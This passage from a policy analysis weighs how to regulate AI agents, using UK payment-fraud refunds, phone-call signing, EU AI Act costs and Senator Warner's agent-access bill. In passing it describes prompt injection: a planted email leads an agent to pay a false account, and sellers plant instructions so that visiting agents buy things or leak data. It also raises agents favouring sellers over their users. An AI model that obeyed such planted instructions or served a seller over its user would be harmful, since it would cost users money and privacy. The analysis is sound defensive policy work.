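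The latest figures are less encouraging. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that losses from authorised payments rose 22% on a year earlier, to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and that cases rose 25%. Late reporting probably doesn't explain most of the rise in cases, since 69% were purchase scams, which victims usually discover when the goods fail to arrive. Firms returned 65% of the money, according to the same article. For claims that qualify under the rule, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts repayment at 88% by value over the 18 months to March 2026.

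Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. According to Frontier, losses from international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. The consumer group Which? (2026) also points to a sharp increase in fraud between accounts at the same bank, which the scheme doesn't cover either.

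The rule costs payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in addition to refunds. After these costs, Frontier calculates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule also prevented frauds that victims hadn't yet reported, but caused the whole increase in international fraud, the result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still considers a net benefit likely because it expects that fraud would have grown without the rule. A safer conclusion is that the rule gets more money back to victims and may roughly pay for itself.

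British banks bear part of the cost of wrongful blocking. Since October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, but they must cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer. They don't have to compensate the customer for a lost deal. Frontier found that the extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, but it couldn't quantify the inconvenience to honest customers.

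The British rule applies to agents better than the other precedents do, and it supports placing duties on both the sending and receiving banks. A thief can choose a receiving bank that checks its customers carelessly, but that bank then owes half of each refund. The rule doesn't require either bank to know that an agent made the payment.

The rule would still need new wording, because it protects a consumer whom a criminal has deceived, and in the invoice case only the agent may have read the thief's email. A bank can also refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, and an agent might click past a warning that its owner never saw. So far, banks have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care. A revised rule could treat deceiving a customer's agent as deceiving the customer, and require banks to send warnings to a person.

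Banks also complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started online and 16% by phone or text message. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute, and the regulator plans to publish data on which platforms criminals use, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. For agents, the equivalent would be a contribution from the email service that delivered the planted message or the maker of the framework that acted on it. A fair contribution would depend on records showing where the false account number came from.

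### What signatures did for phone calls

A caller can make a phone display almost any number, much as an agent can tell a website that it is a Chrome browser. A 2019 American law required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the caller's phone company signs each call at one of three levels. Level A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number. Level B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that the customer may use the number, and level C means it knows only where the call entered its network. Large companies had to start signing calls by June 2021, and most of the rest by June 2023.

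Automated calls remain common. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about automated calls fell much further, from 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in fiscal year 2024, although some people may have stopped answering or complaining.

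A phone company's signature on a call can be false. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at level A, although the caller had no right to use the number displayed. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

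An illegal call can also carry a correct signature, because a scammer can rent genuine numbers and the phone company can then truthfully sign the calls at level A. Monthly figures from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, have regularly shown automated calls arriving with valid signatures and many ordinary calls losing theirs on older parts of the network. A phone company therefore can't safely block every unsigned call.

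### Making phone companies answer for their customers

The FCC also made phone companies responsible for the traffic they accept. Each must describe its precautions in the Robocall Mitigation Database, and since September 2021 other companies have had to refuse calls sent directly by a provider not listed there. Rules adopted in 2022 require gateway carriers, the American companies that first receive calls from abroad, to sign unsigned calls, answer call-tracing requests within 24 hours, and block illegal traffic when the FCC notifies them.

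The FCC had its clearest success when it blocked specific companies. In July 2022 it ordered carriers to stop accepting traffic from eight providers linked to a huge campaign selling car warranties, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. But YouMail's estimate for all automated calls rose from 50.3 billion in 2022 to 55 billion in 2023, so increases in other automated calls outweighed the drop.

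A phone company can't usually hear what a caller says or check whether the person called had agreed to be contacted, so it has to rely on signs such as thousands of very short calls. A dishonest provider can also start again fairly cheaply. The FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database in August 2025, but their owners could try to register new ones. The FCC also adopted a $100 filing fee that year and a basic fine of $10,000 for false information. By comparison, some of the spam sellers could lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue when they changed banks.

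Phone companies that block calls because of suspicious patterns must give lawful callers a free way to dispute mistakes, and they must make every effort to let emergency calls through. A clinic whose reminders are blocked can have the block lifted, but nobody has to compensate it for missed appointments.

### What follows for signed agents

Some agents now sign their web requests, but these signatures give a website less information than a level A call signature would, because they identify the agent's vendor but not its user. Vendors could add levels. One might mean that the vendor had verified the user's identity, and a higher one might mean that it had verified the user's authority over the account. Vendors would need to face a penalty, as Lingo did, for claiming a level they hadn't checked.

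Signatures could also help websites decide which vendors to trust. If a vendor kept vouching for abusive agents, websites could refuse its signature, much as phone companies refuse calls from unlisted providers. Refusal would also block the vendor's honest customers, so a website might do better to slow the vendor's traffic or lower its spending limits first.

A new signature would also have to cost more than abuse of the old one earned. Experience with spam sellers suggests asking vendors for a deposit, like the surety bond Werbach proposes for agents. But a deposit large enough to deter a criminal could exclude a two-person start-up, and websites that refused every unsigned agent would shut out many honest ones.

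### Where the comparison stops working

The rules for phone companies are a poor guide to the duties of an email service, which is one of the tool providers in the invoice case. Broughel notes that a handful of companies now host most inboxes, and that their filters did much to control spam. These companies can examine a whole message before delivering it, which a phone company can't do with a call. An email service may therefore be able to recognise planted instructions, though not a false account number, whereas a phone company usually can't recognise a fraudulent call.

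The comparison fails altogether for open-weight models and for frameworks that run on the user's own computer. A bank can refuse a criminal's next payment and a phone company can refuse the next call, but developers can't stop a criminal from using software that he has already downloaded.

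## What rules at each point cost developers and competition

Nobody has worked out what a rule aimed at AI agents costs in practice, as a consultancy roughly did for British payment firms from the first year of their refund rule. Most of the available figures are forecasts, usually from organisations that wanted a law passed, tightened or relaxed.

### Estimates for the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost at most about €10,000 for a company that makes a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures. Some companies would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats these figures but says there are "no reliable calculations" of the Act's real costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply.

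A company without such procedures would pay far more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) cites a cost of roughly €330,000 for a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. Technical documentation adds €20,000 to €30,000. If both together cost €350,000, a two-person company with 200 customers would need €1,750 from each customer, while a large company with two million customers would need about 18 cents from each.

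A small framework maker faces that bill only if its agent counts as high-risk. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, but its draft guidelines of May 2026 would include many general-purpose agents. The Commission has also proposed simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized companies, which would reduce the €330,000 by an unknown amount.

The closest thing to measured costs is a Commission survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, which received 44 responses in September 2025. About 54% of those who answered the question said they had spent extra money on the duty to train staff in AI because they weren't sure what it required. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% at up to €50,000. These are a few volunteers' own estimates, and EU lawmakers have since softened the duty. The Commission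 ran the survey while preparing to relax the Act, and had produced its earlier €10,000 estimate while trying to get the Act adopted.

Forecasts of savings are also uncertain. The European Commission (2025) expected its package of digital reforms to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, but the package also covers data and cybersecurity. eeNews Europe, a trade publication, reports a forecast of €225 million a year from simpler documentation for smaller companies.

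### What the largest developers pay

The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which was tougher on model providers than the other proposals then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimated €362,500 for internal testing, about €101,000 for outside testing and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was 1.34% of the roughly €61 million needed to build the model. For a model a hundred times larger, the share fell to 0.07% of about €2 billion.

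The share falls because building a larger model costs much more, while checking it costs only a little more and the €360,000 stays the same. The Future Society used generous assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and five extra staff for three months. But it left out the revenue a company loses when a failed test delays a release, which could easily exceed the cost of the test. Its figures are also for a draft of the law, not the final version. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage similarly judged that big companies could mostly manage the heaviest requirements of the EU's code for model providers, though he had other concerns about the draft.

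Official cost figures for SB 53, California's law on large developers, appear to cover only the state's spending, not the developers'. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's justice department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The bill's sponsors argued that it required little beyond what large developers already did voluntarily and put no burden on smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it.

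The Future Society estimated compliance costs of about €1.4 million for the largest model. If a large developer spent that much on SB 53, it would be roughly 0.3% of the $500 million in revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. That is unlikely to drive anyone out of business, but a law that placed similar duties on every framework maker could force some of the smaller ones to close.

### Mobile apps after the EU's data protection law

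The best-known measurement of what happens when a law applies to thousands of small developers concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR required app developers to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and erase that data.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, which they attribute to the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using an economic model of the market, they estimate that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

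Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that the study has no control group of comparable apps that the law didn't affect. They think it probably overestimates the exits, and that other changes in Google's app store may explain them better. Google removes apps for its own reasons, and a clean-up at about the same time would look the same in the data. Their criticism of the exit figures doesn't refute the fall in new apps, but without a control group, that fall could have other causes too.

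The study also doesn't put a value on privacy. NBER, which published the study, notes in its summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), that apps became less intrusive. Losing an app that survived only by selling its users' data may not matter much.

The result applies best to a duty on every tool provider, because the registry of tool servers resembles an app store, with a few popular products and thousands of obscure ones. If a third of the 21,643 registered servers disappeared, users would lose about 7,200. They might hardly notice at first, since companies' official servers account for most of the measured downloads. A fall in the number of new servers would matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which would have become popular.

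It applies less well to framework makers, many of whom charge for their products or give them away, so a safety duty wouldn't cut off their income the way restrictions on advertising data did for some apps. It has very little bearing on rules for five or ten large model developers, because they can afford the paperwork and few new companies could enter that market even without it.

If small framework makers left, more of the market would go to companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which already own prominent frameworks. Regulators would find these companies easier to supervise, but customers would have fewer alternatives to an agent made by the company that supplies the model.

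### What a duty asks of an unpaid developer

A volunteer who maintains a framework usually has no legal department and no list of users. Suppose a law required every framework that can make payments to include a list of approved accounts. The volunteer might write that feature in a weekend, but would then have to document it, make sure other people's contributions didn't break it, and answer a regulator's questions, perhaps for years. The Parliament's 2023 draft would have required model providers, including those of open-source models, to keep documentation for ten years.

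Reporting duties could be expensive too. The Commission estimates that reporting one cybersecurity incident costs €440. At that rate, OpenClaw's maintainers would have spent about €150,000 if they had needed to file a separate report for each of the 341 malicious add-ons found in their public collection. A sensible law would state that one report can cover the whole campaign.

The final AI Act is much less strict. It exempts providers of open-source models from most documentation duties unless a model poses systemic risk, and it exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules. The Act also exempts free tools, and the revised Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial software.

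Companies could use any such exemption to avoid the rule. A company could publish its framework for free without the payment check and earn money from hosting or support. Lawmakers can prevent this by ending the exemption once a company makes money from the software. The Directive does this by making a company that sells an agent liable for the free components inside it.

They can't do the same for someone who downloads the free framework and runs it privately. The people who lose protection are honest users who accept the default settings, such as the small firm with its $8,000 invoice, because a fraudster could have deleted the check anyway.

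The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, gives light duties to "stewards" and exempts them from fines. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source software intended for commercial use. A similar rule for agents could reach many users without burdening individual volunteers, since companies back at least ten of the 15 leading open-source frameworks.

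### The case for agents that users control

Letting websites and banks decide which agents to admit costs the state almost nothing, because it doesn't have to run a registry or pay inspectors. The burden falls on the makers of rival agents and their customers, and it doesn't appear in anyone's compliance budget.

Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, gives the example of Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack. Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack's data, while negotiating for preferential rights to data on other platforms. Boulos argues that competition law is a poor remedy because it addresses monopoly abuses, whereas blocking is common throughout the industry. He wants users to have a legal right to access their data and the systems that hold it. He is head of policy at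 Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) makes the fullest case for agents that answer only to their users. It distinguishes a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who deals with both sides and may profit from each. Today's large platforms are go-betweens, and an agent supplied by one would probably be a go-between too, favouring the platform's own products or those of sellers who pay for advertising.

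Kapoor and colleagues call these "platform agents" and expect them to dominate unless somebody intervenes. Platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI. Users would also find it hard to leave a platform agent, because after several years it would have a detailed record of their habits that a new agent would lack.

An "agent advocate", by contrast, would run on the user's own computer or on a private cloud server. It could compare prices across shops, combine several social media feeds, or move its user to a better service. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues propose:

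- public support for computing power and for capable open models
- shared standards that let agents identify themselves and work with different services
- competition rules that stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps require platforms to provide an API.

Independent agent makers need open models because a company that supplies a closed model could change its terms or start a rival agent. This need conflicts with proposals to regulate mainly through model providers. A strict duty on everyone who releases a model might prevent some misuse, but it would also make independent agent makers more dependent on a few large companies.

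Kapoor and colleagues accept that people may prefer a platform's agent for its convenience, that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that criminals can use independent agents too. They reply that agent advocates are meant to solve only the problem of platform power, and that other safeguards must deal with the rest. That is fair, but they go too far in calling their proposal a "pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Platforms would lose revenue, and a bank that could no longer refuse an agent might have to repay some of the losses the agent caused.

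### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would turn part of this programme into law. He released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it is before the Senate's commerce committee.

The June text, published by Senator Mark Warner's office as the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, would apply to online services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. These services include shops, social media, AI services and personal finance, so the bill might cover the largest banks but would not cover a smaller one such as Truist. Each covered service would have to maintain an interface that lets a customer's chosen agent act "on the same terms as a user".

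A platform could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks. It could also set security standards, which it would have to file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to explain why, report the refusal and give the agent's provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

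In return, agents would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, protect the user's data, keep records and avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense. They couldn't use the data for advertising, and no contract could waive these duties. Every provider would have to register with the FTC.

The bill's definition of a provider includes someone who runs an agent only for themselves. A person who installed OpenClaw at home and wanted it to use Amazon's interface would therefore have to register with a federal agency and take on the same duties as a company. Hobbyists might well ignore the interface and keep using an ordinary browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that work through a browser. Perplexity's Comet works this way, so the bill might not settle Perplexity's dispute with Amazon.

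*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) presents Senator Warner's bill as a successor to American rules that successfully opened markets to competition. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission required telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own equipment, and a 1996 law required phone companies to let departing customers keep their numbers. But it is much harder to prove that an agent is loyal than to check that a telephone works on the network.

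Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet audit agents in the way the bill assumes. A model's explanation of its reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it acted, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to tell which one is responsible for a bad result. An agent that buys the wrong coat may have misjudged the customer's taste or favoured a seller, and the record may not show which. She thinks Congress could push the technology forward, but worries about the FTC's independence now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. The EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act.

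The bill would also cost the government more than leaving platforms to decide. The FTC would have to assess every registered agent provider, review fees and hear appeals. By comparison, California expects to need eight staff to oversee a few large developers.

### The platforms' security and privacy reply

Platforms can answer that their refusals protect customers. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that compulsory access could expand a platform's "attack surface", the places where an intruder might get in. Sellers could also use prompt injection to make visiting agents buy things or reveal personal information. The June draft would let the FTC accept self-attested registrations and take up to 180 days to evaluate each one, so a careless or dishonest agent could apparently operate for months before anyone checked it.

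The draft bill allows a platform to shut out an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud. To shut out an agent after a first fraud, a bank would presumably have to show that the agent had broken one of its filed security standards. The bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. A bank that had to admit agents under those conditions would have even more reason to adopt terms like Citi's, which put the loss on the customer.

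The privacy objection has a precedent. Facebook once let outside apps collect data through its interface, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from one of them to target millions of people with political advertising. Most were friends of the app's users and had never installed it. The draft excludes other people's content from its definition of a user's social media data, but an agent with access "on the same terms" as the user could presumably still read friends' posts. Stanford HAI (2026), a university AI institute, adds that agents carry what they learn from one service to another, so privacy rules designed for separate apps are no longer enough.

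These are serious risks, but blocking agents doesn't remove them. Customers can still give an agent their password, which is less safe than an interface with limited, revocable permissions. Such an interface would also help regulators judge a platform's motives. If a shop lets its own agent place orders but not a rival's, it should have to explain why the rival's agent is more dangerous. Sometimes it will have a good reason, since it can monitor and repair its own agent.

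### Which costs anyone has measured

The evidence is thinnest where a rule would affect the most small developers. The table leaves out the benefits of each rule.

| Point | Best available figure | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model | Estimate for a 2023 draft, by an organisation that favoured stricter rules |
| Framework maker | About €10,000 for a high-risk system if good procedures exist; perhaps €350,000 if not | Official estimates from before the Act applied |
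| Tool provider | None for agents; a third of apps lost and new ones halved after the GDPR | Measured in another market, with disputed causes |
| Receiving platform that must prevent fraud | £44 million to £56 million a year for British payment firms, besides refunds | Estimate from the rule's first year, commissioned by the regulator |
| Receiving platform that excludes agents | None | Apparently unstudied |
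| Receiving platform that must admit agents | None | Apparently unstudied |

Researchers could start to fill the gap in evidence on exclusion now, because American banks are restricting agents at different times and to different degrees. They could compare how many customers at each bank move their savings to better accounts and how many report stolen money. This would give a first indication of what the restrictions cost customers and how much theft they prevent.
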